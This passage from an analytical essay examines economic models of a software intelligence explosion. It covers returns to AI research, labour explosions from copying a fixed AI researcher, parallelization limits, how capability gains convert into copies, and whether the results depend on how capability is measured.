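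Applying r to AI researchers requires assuming that AI labour affects software in the same way as human labour. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicit. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single total called "R&D effort", and assume that only the total matters for progress. This lets them use the record of human research to predict the effect of AI research. They separate the return to research from the increase in research effort that occurs as AI systems become more capable, and they call that increase the hardest part of the loop to measure.

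Whitfill and Wu go further and assume that AI can perfectly replace human researchers. In their model, total labour is the number of humans plus the number of AI copies that the available chips can run. The number of copies is proportional to the quality of the algorithms, so θ is 1 by assumption. They treat all labour as equally good, so the model can represent a better AI researcher only as a larger number of ordinary ones.

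Treating the two kinds of labour as interchangeable also applies the human record to conditions it doesn't cover. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, computing power per employee at OpenAI grew about 1.6-fold a year. In a software intelligence explosion, it would halve every time research labour doubled. A return measured while computing power per researcher was rising may not apply when it is falling.

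Another difference could make AI labour more productive than the record suggests. Erdil and colleagues warn that as a field grows, its new researchers may be less productive than its existing ones. If so, effective labour grew more slowly than the number of authors, and the estimates understate the return to researchers of constant quality. An AI company that runs more copies of one system doesn't have this problem, because all the copies are equally capable.

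## More copies of the same AI researcher

An AI company could multiply its research labour without making any of its systems more intelligent. Suppose every copy of its AI researcher is as capable as a good human researcher and stays at that level. If the copies find a way to halve the computing power each of them needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, and the larger group can look for further reductions.

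Ord calls this a labour explosion. The idea is older than the recent economic models. Ord notes that Solomonoff in 1985 and the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1999 and 2003 made labour grow with technology in the same way, although in their equations AI labour made computer hardware improve faster.

Ord's view that a labour explosion sets a lower bound on what could happen is reasonable, since the option of also making the systems more intelligent can't leave a company worse off if it chooses well. But it is a useful lower bound only if a labour explosion is itself possible, which requires:

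- AI systems that can do every part of AI research;
- inference efficiency that keeps improving fast enough;
- copies that add to one another's work instead of repeating it.

If one of these is missing, the lower bound could be close to no acceleration at all.

### Twenty million researchers

The workforce would be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size by dividing the text that a company's chips can generate in a day by the text that one day of a researcher's work requires. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI alone has enough computing power for running AI systems to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI systems generated an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher-day. This gives

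10^13 tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers,

or 20 million. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens per researcher-day, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025). Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla compared the tokens AI systems process in a day with the tokens a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. They estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks AI systems could already do. Chan and colleagues apply the method to a future system with the abilities of an expert AI researcher, and assume it will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

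Token counts don't measure results, since a system that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach may generate as many tokens as one that solves the problem. The calculation also assumes that all of the company's capacity for running AI systems goes to research, including the part that now serves customers. But the workforce would be very large even if these assumptions were badly wrong. If a day of expert research took a hundred times as many tokens as assumed, and the company used only a tenth of its capacity for research, it would still have 20,000 AI researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers.

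The headcount also leaves out speed. Twenty million copies working at human speed generate as many tokens per day as about 670,000 copies working 30 times as fast. With the Forethought model's median exponents, the smaller, faster group would improve software about twice as quickly. A company therefore can't predict its research output from the number of tokens alone.

### Work that no copy can do

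If an AI system can't do some part of AI research, a million copies of it can't either. Human researchers have to do that part, and their number does not grow when software improves.

Tadepalli works out how much this limits research. Suppose AI can do a share m of research tasks, and σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. With unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

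1 ÷ (1 − m)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about 6 times if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times if it can do 90 percent. If extra work on one task can't make up for any shortage on another, σ is zero and the limits fall to 2 and 10. A company could therefore gain a lot from copies that do most of the work, but the gain would level off as it approached the limit.

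The company could raise the limit by automating more tasks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But a system that takes over a task it couldn't do before is more capable. If capability stays fixed, the company can't automate more tasks this way, so a labour explosion needs full automation from the beginning.

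AI systems have not reached that point, although they are getting closer. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI can already run a great many copies of GPT-6, so a shortage of copies doesn't explain these failures.

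### Returns when only running costs fall

Once AI can do all the research, the workforce grows as fast as running costs fall. According to price data that Chan and colleagues cite from Cottier and colleagues, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, the same budget would pay for a hundred times as many copies after about eight months to two years.

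Part of this fall came from better hardware, which does not count when the stock of chips is fixed. Tadepalli uses an estimate that excludes hardware gains. By this estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in copies would take almost four years. Human researchers produced most of this progress, so a fully automated company could start at a faster pace.

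Whether the pace would keep rising depends on the returns to research, r, for inference efficiency. Existing estimates mostly use training efficiency, which is a serious mismatch here. If capability is fixed, learning to train the same AI researcher at half the cost doesn't help a company run more copies of the one it already has.

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this in an appendix to the Forethought paper, where they estimate r for efficiency improvements only. They start from 1.4, the figure for training efficiency in computer vision, and convert it using their estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts running costs by a factor of two to four. The factor is two if the company halves both the size of the system and the data used to train it, and four if the whole saving comes from a smaller system. They choose a value between the two and lower r to about 1.

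Davidson and Houlden then raise their estimate of r to between 1 and 2, because companies have other ways to cut running costs. For example, a company can train a small system to imitate a large one, send easy tasks to smaller systems, remove parts of a network that contribute little, or store its numbers less precisely. It can also save intermediate results instead of computing them again. They conclude that r is still fairly likely to be above 1 without any gains in capability.

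That conclusion is too favourable to a software intelligence explosion. Their main estimate falls by 70 percent, from 4 to 1.2, after reductions for fixed hardware and for returns that worsen over time. The appendix leaves out these reductions, although they apply to efficiency as much as to capability. The same cut would lower the efficiency-only range to between 0.3 and 0.6.

A direct comparison for computer vision gives a value between the two. OpenAI's measurements imply that inference efficiency in image recognition doubled about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, while the number of authors in the field doubled about every 13 months between 2012 and 2022. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 0.9. This figure is rough because the periods don't match, but it doesn't require a conversion from training efficiency.

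Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 for recent language models, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff at AI companies. His figure for efficiency growth, about 2.5-fold a year, averages the GPQA Diamond figure with three estimates based on training. The GPQA Diamond figure alone would give returns of about 1.4. In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency returns are above 1 in 56 percent of cases, and the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty about an explosion than all other inputs combined.

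Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI put computing power at two thirds of research input and show it growing faster than staff. Including it raises the continuous growth rate of total input from 0.86 to 1.15 a year, which lowers the return from 1.07 to 0.80. If computing power then stops growing, only labour's one-third share still contributes, and the return falls to about 0.27. Cheaper copies alone are therefore about as likely as not to sustain an acceleration if researchers can do without more computing power for experiments, and unlikely to if they can't.

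A labour explosion could go around its feedback loop faster, an advantage that r does not capture. Ord calls the time for one loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach a vertical asymptote unless this time rapidly approaches zero, however large the improvements are. Training a better AI researcher from scratch can take months. Storing a system's numbers less precisely, or saving its intermediate results, only changes how an existing system runs, so the extra copies could start work much sooner. However, these efficiency gains are limited, because a number takes at least one bit to store.

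### How many researchers can work at once

A rapidly growing workforce helps only if its members have useful work to do. In the standard equations, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether the company has a hundred or a hundred million. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) argues that a field can use only so much research effort at any given time.

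A factory can at least double its output by doubling all its inputs and doing everything twice, but a research company that does everything twice gets a second, worthless description of the same algorithm. Extra researchers help only if the company can divide the work into different tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. The research effort that counts is the smaller of the effort the company has and the effort this technology lets it use.

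Trammell gives two reasons why AI research has such a ceiling. Training runs and experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once without making any single experiment shorter. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. A company can't avoid these constraints by trying every possible system. Even if each of a system's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible systems.

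A ceiling on how many copies can work usefully at the same time could greatly reduce the value of adding more. If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million equally capable copies, its software would improve about 16 times as fast under the median exponents of the Forethought model. If only 200,000 of the copies could work usefully at once, the speed-up would be about fourfold. Running costs could then keep halving without increasing research output.

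The ceiling can rise, because better tools make it easier to divide and combine work. Trammell finds that the outcome depends on how fast it rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the level of technology, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration.

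An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more than the difficulty of parallelizing their work. The historical record may therefore contain little evidence about a limit on parallelization that AI companies would reach only with millions of researchers.

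AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together, but that number would still be limited.

Unlike the members of a human team, copies of one system also tend to make the same mistakes and overlook the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Further training could eventually give the copies more varied ways of thinking than a human team has, but they would then no longer strictly be copies of the same researcher.

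*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the stronger claim that new insights in AI research come one after another and that extra copies do not help produce them. On this view, a system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in a few days, while a hundred systems at human speed would still need a year. The claim comes from a theoretical model, not an experiment, and is probably too strong. Researchers often pursue several ideas in parallel when only one has to succeed, and a larger group can try more.

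If the claim is even partly right, though, much of the growth in labour would be of the less useful kind. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold increase in effective compute might produce 1,000 times as many copies, each more capable but only four times as fast. Most of the increase in the quantity of labour would then come from the extra copies rather than from their speed.

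Nobody knows where the ceiling is, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making it cheaper to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The ceiling for that problem would be the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the ceiling moves. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of further improvements, which historical data mix.

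### How much of Good's premise is left

A labour explosion does not depend on more intelligent systems being better at designing AI, because no system becomes more intelligent. Labour is measured in copies of a fixed researcher. Since all the copies have the same abilities, no scale of intelligence is needed to compare weaker systems with stronger ones.

Better design still feeds back into further design, but by increasing the number of designers rather than the intelligence of the next designer, as in Good's argument. The number of designers is easier to measure than intelligence and does not have to represent general ability. The result is also more limited than the one Good described, in which machines far surpass human intelligence. A labour explosion could fill a company's chips with AI researchers that are each no better than the people they replaced.

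Full automation brings back part of the claim that intelligence is one quantity. Good's argument requires all intellectual abilities to rise together, while a labour explosion requires all the abilities used in AI research to have reached human level by the time it starts, including the judgement to choose experiments and the skill to coordinate a very large group. These abilities may all arrive at about the same time if one general trait underlies them, but if they are largely separate, the company has to wait for the slowest to develop. It could then combine several specialised systems, so full automation doesn't strictly require a single trait, but the equations assume the complete set of abilities without explaining how it comes about.

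The same set of abilities also has to remain sufficient to find further improvements. In the standard equations, improvements can get harder to find, but enough additional labour can always find the next one. Some later saving might depend on an idea that no number of researchers at the original level would have, and the company could then continue only by building a better researcher.

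## Better AI researchers, and how capability is converted into labour

A company may speed up its research by building a better AI researcher instead of running more copies of the old one. Models of a software intelligence explosion count that gain as extra copies of the old system, which requires a rate for converting improvements in capability into numbers of copies.

### One new researcher for four old ones

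Suppose a company uses a doubling of training efficiency to train a system with twice the effective compute. Epoch AI and Chan et al. count this as one doubling of labour. Davidson and Houlden use a conversion factor of 2, so they count it as two doublings.

The new system takes about as much computing power to run as the old one. The company trained both with the same amount of actual computing power, and if it divides that power efficiently between system size and data, the two systems are about the same size. The factor of 2 is therefore a claim about individual researchers, that one copy of the new system does as much for AI research as four copies of the old one.

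With the Forethought paper's median exponents, four copies improve software only about 1.5 times (4^0.3) as fast as one copy. If the factor is 1, the new system is worth two old copies, and the speed-up is about 1.2. Much of the disagreement about capability is over which of these two speed-ups is closer to the truth.

The number of copies an improvement is worth also depends on how badly copies work together. At the median exponents, an improvement that makes progress 1.5 times as fast is worth about 3.9 copies. In an online discussion, Davidson preferred a stronger stepping-on-toes effect, with λ at 0.4 instead of 0.6, and noted that there is little evidence to settle the value. The same improvement would then be worth about 7.6 copies. An estimate of the conversion factor therefore means little without an estimate of λ.

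### Where the factor of 2 comes from

Davidson and Houlden settle on a factor of 2. Toy machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, and they give the experiments more weight.

A footnote explains that each figure is a sum:

conversion factor = N + 0.5

N is the number of times output per unit of running compute doubles when effective training compute doubles. The 0.5 reflects the difference between better algorithms and more chips. A company that doubles effective compute with more chips gets a larger system, which needs about 1.4 times as much compute to run. Better algorithms avoid that increase, so the same compute can run about 1.4 times as many copies, which is half a doubling.

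Subtracting the 0.5 gives an N of 1.2 for the toy experiments and 2.0 for human productivity. Davidson similarly summarises the evidence as showing that doubling training compute doubles output per unit of running compute one to two times. The footnote's estimates of N come from the third part of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), an earlier and much longer model of how quickly AI could advance.

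An experiment can estimate N because training compute can partly replace the compute used to run a system. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of game-playing programs that simulate possible continuations before each move. A small program can match a larger one by simulating more continuations. If doubling the training compute cuts the running compute needed to play equally well by a factor of 2.3, N is 1.2, because 2^1.2 is about 2.3.

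This is a real measurement, but games are quite different from research. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can simulate thousands of continuations with little compute. An AI researcher can't simulate the result of a training run in the same way, so extra thinking may be a poorer substitute for good judgement in research than in games. If so, N would be higher in research.

Games could also understate the factor because a program that simulates more continuations is more like one researcher who thinks for longer than like a larger team. In the Forethought model, a doubling of thinking speed is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies. If an N of 1.2 measured longer thinking, it would be worth 2.0 doublings of copies, and the conversion factor would be 2.5 instead of 1.7.

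The figure from human productivity can't be used to estimate N without an extra step. Productivity studies can show how much more an able worker produces than a less able one, but they don't show how much ability a given amount of training compute adds. That has to be estimated separately.

Other estimates of the conversion are lower. *Appendix: Estimating the relationship between algorithmic improvement and labor production* suggests that labour rises with algorithmic improvement to the power of about 1.1. It presents this figure as a guess and suggests that the trade-off between training and running compute could provide a better estimate.

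### From 1.4 to 1.2

The conversion factor enters the estimate of r at the first of five steps. Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for computer vision and adjust it as follows:

- **1.4 to 2.8, for capability.** They multiply by the conversion factor of 2.
- **2.8 to 4, for improvements after the main training run.** These include further training on selected examples, better prompts and tools that let a system carry out longer tasks. Davidson judged that they raise r by a factor of between 1 and 2, and used 1.45.
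- **4 to 3, for experiments.** Researchers have been able to run more experiments of a given size each year, which would stop if computing power stopped growing. The reduction is modest because the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs has not grown anyway.
- **3 to 1.7, for the scale of hardware.** Each new generation of hardware has let researchers find easy improvements that work only at that scale. Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision has efficiency doubling every 9 months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months at a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16.
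- **1.7 to 1.2, for returns that worsen over time.** They assume that software can become about ten billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, and that r falls by an equal amount with each tenfold gain until it reaches zero. Three tenfold gains by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5.

Most of these steps rely heavily on judgement. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3.5 to hold useful conversations and giving it a convenient interface. It was plainly an improvement, but there is no obvious way to measure how many times it doubled software quality.

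For the last step, an earlier version that Davidson posted online multiplied the fall of 0.17 per tenfold gain by six, for a total of 1.02, then reduced this to about 0.5 as a matter of judgement. The published version multiplies by three, which fits its assumption of one tenfold gain every two years. Using the full 1.02 would have given a median of about 0.7.

The table repeats the calculation with different conversion factors. The column for a factor of 2 comes from the Forethought paper, and the others are new calculations that keep every later adjustment in the same proportion.

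| Value of r after each step | Factor 1 | Factor 1.7 | Factor 2 | Factor 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Capability | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Experiments | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.8 |
| Scale of hardware | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Worsening returns | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Chance that r is above 1 | 27% | 51% | 58% | 68% |

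The chances in the last row use Davidson and Houlden's range, from a third to three times the median, with equal proportional changes treated as equally likely. Using a factor of 1 instead of 2 lowers the chance of acceleration from more than half to about one in four.

Break-even is a factor of about 1.67, almost exactly what the toy experiments suggest. On that evidence alone, the model would predict neither acceleration nor slowdown. The published median is clearly above 1 only because Davidson and Houlden also give weight to evidence from human productivity, which they trust less.

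Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They use a factor of 1 but leave out the reductions for experiments, hardware and worsening returns, so the historical estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 stay above the threshold. Applying the later steps in the table to their highest estimate, 1.9 for language models, lowers it to about 0.8. An r above 1 requires either a large gain from capability or smaller reductions than Davidson and Houlden make.

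### If capability gains count for nothing

Davidson and Houlden consider r fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability, but the last three adjustments would cut their efficiency-only range from between 1 and 2 to between 0.3 and 0.6. Those adjustments may apply differently to inference efficiency. The reduction for hardware comes from comparing two measurements of training efficiency, but gains in inference efficiency such as storing a system's numbers less precisely don't depend on larger training clusters. Researchers can also test many ways of running a system with less computing power without training a new one, so a fixed supply of it might hold them back less. If only the reduction for worsening returns applied, the range would be 0.7 to 1.4, with the threshold of 1 close to the middle.

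Even that reduction is uncertain, because the assumed distance to the limits is for training efficiency, and the efficiency of running models could be closer to its limit or further from it. The range of 0.3 to 0.6 is what results if the authors' corrections carry over in full, not a measurement. It doesn't independently confirm the 0.6 in the table, because both calculations start from the same figure for computer vision.

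The discussion in *Appendix* includes other efficiency-only estimates of about 1, 1.5 and 1.6. One participant gave even odds that efficiency alone would produce an explosion, at least for a time, but put the chance of an explosion from software as a whole at about 85 percent. Davidson likewise told a more sceptical forecaster that the main reason to expect a software explosion was that capability improvements matter much more than the forecaster had assumed.

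### Steady gains and their critics

A constant conversion factor, like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, has to hold over a very wide range. With a factor of 2, a tenfold gain in training efficiency makes each AI researcher worth a hundred old ones, and a thousandfold gain makes each worth a million. The evidence for the factor concerns much smaller differences, but the model assumes that every later improvement is worth as much as the early ones.

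David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* disputes that intelligence would grow so steadily. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest, and that machines eventually meet physical limits. He also argues that performance tends to grow much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Chess and Go programs, for example, have gained playing strength at a roughly constant rate while their computing power grew exponentially.

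The recent models already allow for limits and for ideas becoming harder to find, and modellers estimate r from historical data from a period when researchers already faced this difficulty. Thorstad's general point about ideas therefore doesn't show that r is below 1, because the data might show that better tools and more labour outweigh the difficulty.

The argument about performance and resources is more damaging because it concerns the conversion itself. If each doubling of training compute adds a fixed amount of skill, and each addition helps research less than the last, the factor declines as AI systems improve. A defender can reply that equal gains in chess rating don't have to be equally useful. A small improvement in a researcher's judgement could save months of failed experiments, even if it barely changes a test score.

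Defenders can also point out that the factor is an estimate, not a principle. Chalmers had to argue that proportional gains were plausible, whereas a company could measure this factor. It could train two systems with different amounts of effective compute, give them the same research problem and count how many copies of the weaker one match the stronger. However, the *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that most of the quantities it uses to describe AI capability are not straightforward to measure, at least today. An experiment would also have to cover a wide range of systems to show that the factor stays constant.

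The declining r in the Forethought model could be taken to include a declining factor, since r is the product of the two. But the rate of decline is based on a guess about the distance to the limits, not on evidence about researchers. Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be wrong in either direction.

### When copies are no substitute

Tadepalli's comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford suggests instead that the factor is too low. Davidson and Houlden themselves expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. They also cite *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress, which predicts that superhuman AI coders would make progress 5 times as fast and superhuman AI researchers would make it 417 times as fast.

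In those forecasts, going from 5 to 417 is a further speed-up of about 83 times. With the median exponents, a company would need about 2.5 million times as many copies to get the same speed-up from numbers alone. The forecast of 417 may be far too high, but if better judgement produces anything like that gain, converting it into copies gives a number with no practical meaning.

Participants in a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity* imagined Ava, a digital machine-learning researcher of human ability, and disagreed about how quickly the value of each extra copy would fall. One was confident that output would rise roughly in proportion to the number of Avas, because a system that flexible could adapt to different work. Another accepted this for the first few copies but expected a large company staffed entirely by Avas to become "a literal groupthink factory".

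If the second participant is right, copying Ava produces a weaker labour explosion, but an improvement in Ava's judgement is worth more copies. Acceleration depends on how much faster research goes after the improvement, and we can't learn that by counting one better Ava as a very large number of ordinary ones.

Modellers can avoid comparing average researchers directly with a genius by taking small steps. They can ask how many average researchers equal someone slightly better, then how many of those equal someone better still. If each step is worth four copies of the previous researcher, ten steps are worth about a million copies of the first. It doesn't matter that a million copies would get in each other's way, because no company would ever assemble them.

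This is a good defence of copies as a unit of account, but it makes the assumption of steady gains even more important, because an error in one step repeats in all the others. If each step is worth three copies instead of four, ten steps are worth 59,000 copies instead of a million. The method would also miss a step at which the better researcher can do something the previous one can't do at all.

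### From people to AI systems

Studies of human productivity are useful here only if differences among people are a guide to differences among AI systems. One way to connect the two is through brain size. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 summary of Davidson's earlier model, notes that a 10 percent larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. If the same gain applied to each further 10 percent increase, tripling brain size would add about 58 points, or 3.8 standard deviations of 15 points each.

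Making an AI system three times as large takes about ten times as much training compute, because a larger system also needs more data. The human comparison therefore suggests a gain of 3.8 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. This extrapolates far beyond the data, since nobody has a brain three times the normal size. The correlation also doesn't show that size alone causes the difference in IQ.

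The same source compares humans with chimpanzees to argue that the gain for AI could be even larger. Humans have about three times as many connections between brain cells as chimpanzees, but only one to two times as long to learn. An AI system three times as large would usually also be trained on three times as much data. But evolution also changed how human brains work, and humans learn from a culture that chimpanzees don't have, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

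Results from AI systems point to a smaller gain. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates about one standard deviation of human ability for each tenfold increase, with large uncertainty. It compares three OpenAI systems, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each probably using about ten times as much compute as the one before. Each did about one standard deviation better than its predecessor in competitive programming, with similar results on a mathematics contest. The paper's alternative estimate, based on brain size and IQ, is two to six standard deviations.

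This gap greatly affects what the conversion factor implies. With a factor of 2, a tenfold gain in training efficiency makes each researcher worth 100 old ones. A researcher who is one standard deviation better then has to be worth about 3.3 ordinary ones if that gain amounts to 3.8 standard deviations, but 100 if it amounts to one.

The claims sound less extreme when expressed as speeds. At the median exponents, they imply that a company that replaced its whole staff with people one standard deviation better would improve its software about 1.4 times as fast in the first case and 4 times as fast in the second. The first seems quite believable. The second is possible in a field where a few good ideas matter more than thousands of ordinary ones, but it needs much stronger evidence.

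If the value of 3.3 is right and AI systems gain one standard deviation for each tenfold increase, the conversion factor falls from 2 to about 0.5. The company would then do at least as well by using its better training methods to make cheaper copies of the same researcher. With the other steps in the table unchanged, r would be about 0.3.

The contest results are not strong enough evidence to establish such a low factor. A standard deviation among people who enter programming contests differs from one in the general population. Winning contests also requires different skills from choosing research problems, and a system might improve faster or slower at the latter.

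An even larger uncertainty is what the tenfold increase in compute refers to. At least some of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning, which is only one stage of training. If this stage took a tenth of the total training compute, increasing it tenfold would raise the total only 1.9-fold. One standard deviation per 1.9-fold increase is about 3.6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, close to the figure from brain size. If a better researcher is still worth 3.3 ordinary ones, the conversion factor would be about 1.9 instead of 0.5.

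## Whether the result depends on how capability is measured

Part of the disagreement over how much effective compute improves an AI researcher is about units. A standard deviation in IQ and a standard deviation in a programming contest are different amounts of improvement, and no rule converts either into research ability. Ord argues that agreeing on one test would not solve the problem, because even if everyone accepted the same ranking of AI systems by intelligence, it would not show how far apart the systems are.

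### Rankings and distances

Ord uses chess as an example. Researchers usually rate chess programs in Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If programs gained 400 points every decade, their odds against a player of fixed strength would grow tenfold each decade. The same progress would be linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. This weakens Thorstad's contrast between the steady improvement of chess programs and the exponential growth of their computing power, because the improvement is steady only in Elo points.

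Odds are a natural scale for chess because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) points out that few other skills work like this. A system that beats another in 99.9 percent of coding contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming.

General measures of AI have the same problem. The evaluation organisation METR reports a time horizon for each system, which is how long a task takes a human if the system succeeds at such tasks half the time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on about 50 benchmarks into one number. Time horizons have risen exponentially and the index has risen roughly in a straight line, but Lewis argues that both show essentially the same progress on different scales. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one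 of 719 minutes. If time horizon were proportional to capability, that single update would have added more capability than all previous AI research combined.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as a mapping from relations between things to relations between numbers. Lengths can be added and their differences compared because two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. The relation "at least as capable as" gives only an order, and squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms preserves that order. A ranking alone is therefore not enough to compare differences in capability.

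A model of capability therefore needs a scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if its rate of increase is at least proportional to capability raised to a power above 1. They measure capability by comparing a system's error on a set of benchmarks with the lowest achievable error. Capability rises by one unit each time the average ratio of the system's error to that minimum falls by a factor of about 2.7. But error can't fall below the minimum, so capability can't become infinite on this scale, whatever the system can do. A system that starts with 20 times the minimum error can gain only three units.

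### Removing capability from the condition

Cunningham and colleagues found a condition for acceleration that avoids this choice. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if training efficiency grows faster as it reaches higher levels, while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. This happens when

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to training efficiency > 1.

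The return to research is r, measured against total research effort instead of labour alone. The other two factors are elasticities. One is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by one percent, and the other is the percentage rise in capability when training efficiency rises by one percent.

Suppose the three factors are 1.5, 0.4 and 2, which are invented numbers. A 1 percent gain in training efficiency then raises capability by 2 percent, which raises research effort by 0.8 percent. With a return of 1.5, the extra effort would be enough to maintain the old growth rate even if efficiency were 1.2 percent higher, where 1.2 is the product of the three factors. Efficiency is only 1 percent higher, so growth speeds up.

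The table shows what happens if researchers measure capability on a different scale. It assumes that the system's score on the original scale, C, is currently 148.

| Scale for capability | Rise in capability from 1% more training efficiency | Rise in research effort from 1% more capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2% | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| C squared | 4% | 0.2% | 0.8 |
| Natural logarithm of C | 0.4% | 2% | 0.8 |

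This follows from the chain rule. If the new scale rises by k percent for every one percent on the old scale, the first response is k times as large and the second is 1/k times as large. On a logarithmic scale, k changes as capability rises, but at any given level it is the same in both columns and cancels out. Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that the size of each factor depends on how they normalise capability, but the product does not.

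The cancellation works only if both estimates use the same scale. Taking the 2 percent from the top row and the 2 percent from the bottom row would give a product of 4 instead of 0.8. Such a mismatch could easily happen in practice. To estimate how well capability substitutes for extra copies, Cunningham and colleagues had to divide results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of AI systems.

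If capability always cancels, the model can omit it. The percentage by which research effort rises when training efficiency rises by one percent can then replace the last two factors. Once AI does all the research labour, this percentage is the labour response θ multiplied by labour's share of research input, α. The three-factor condition then becomes λαθ > β, the condition that follows from the Forethought equations.

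Measuring training efficiency doesn't require a scale of intelligence either, because researchers only have to recognise when two systems are equally capable. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

This is the best argument that models of a software intelligence explosion don't need Good's single quantity. They depend on how much research effort a gain in efficiency adds, which researchers could in principle work out by measuring computing power and the speed of research. Intelligence may still explain why the effort rises, but it isn't part of the models' condition for an explosion.

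However, the argument removes the need for a scale of capability but still requires a ranking. Suppose a new training method needs a tenth as much compute to reach a given coding score, but half as much to reach a given standard of judgement about experiments. Training efficiency has then risen tenfold by one test and twofold by the other. Rescaling the scores can't reconcile these figures, because the two tests can rank the same systems differently. The definition of training efficiency still treats capability as one thing, at least in assuming that everyone can agree on its levels.

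### Extending the relation to future systems

The chain rule applies at one level of capability at a time, but a forecast has to cover levels that no system has reached. To cover them, forecasters usually assume that some response stays constant. The choice of scale then matters again, because a response that is constant on one scale can change on another.

Suppose two forecasters accept the numbers in the table and know that C is the square of training efficiency, which is now 12.2 times its baseline. The first assumes that research effort will always rise by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in C. The product in the table then stays at 0.8, and progress keeps accelerating with a return to research of 1.5.

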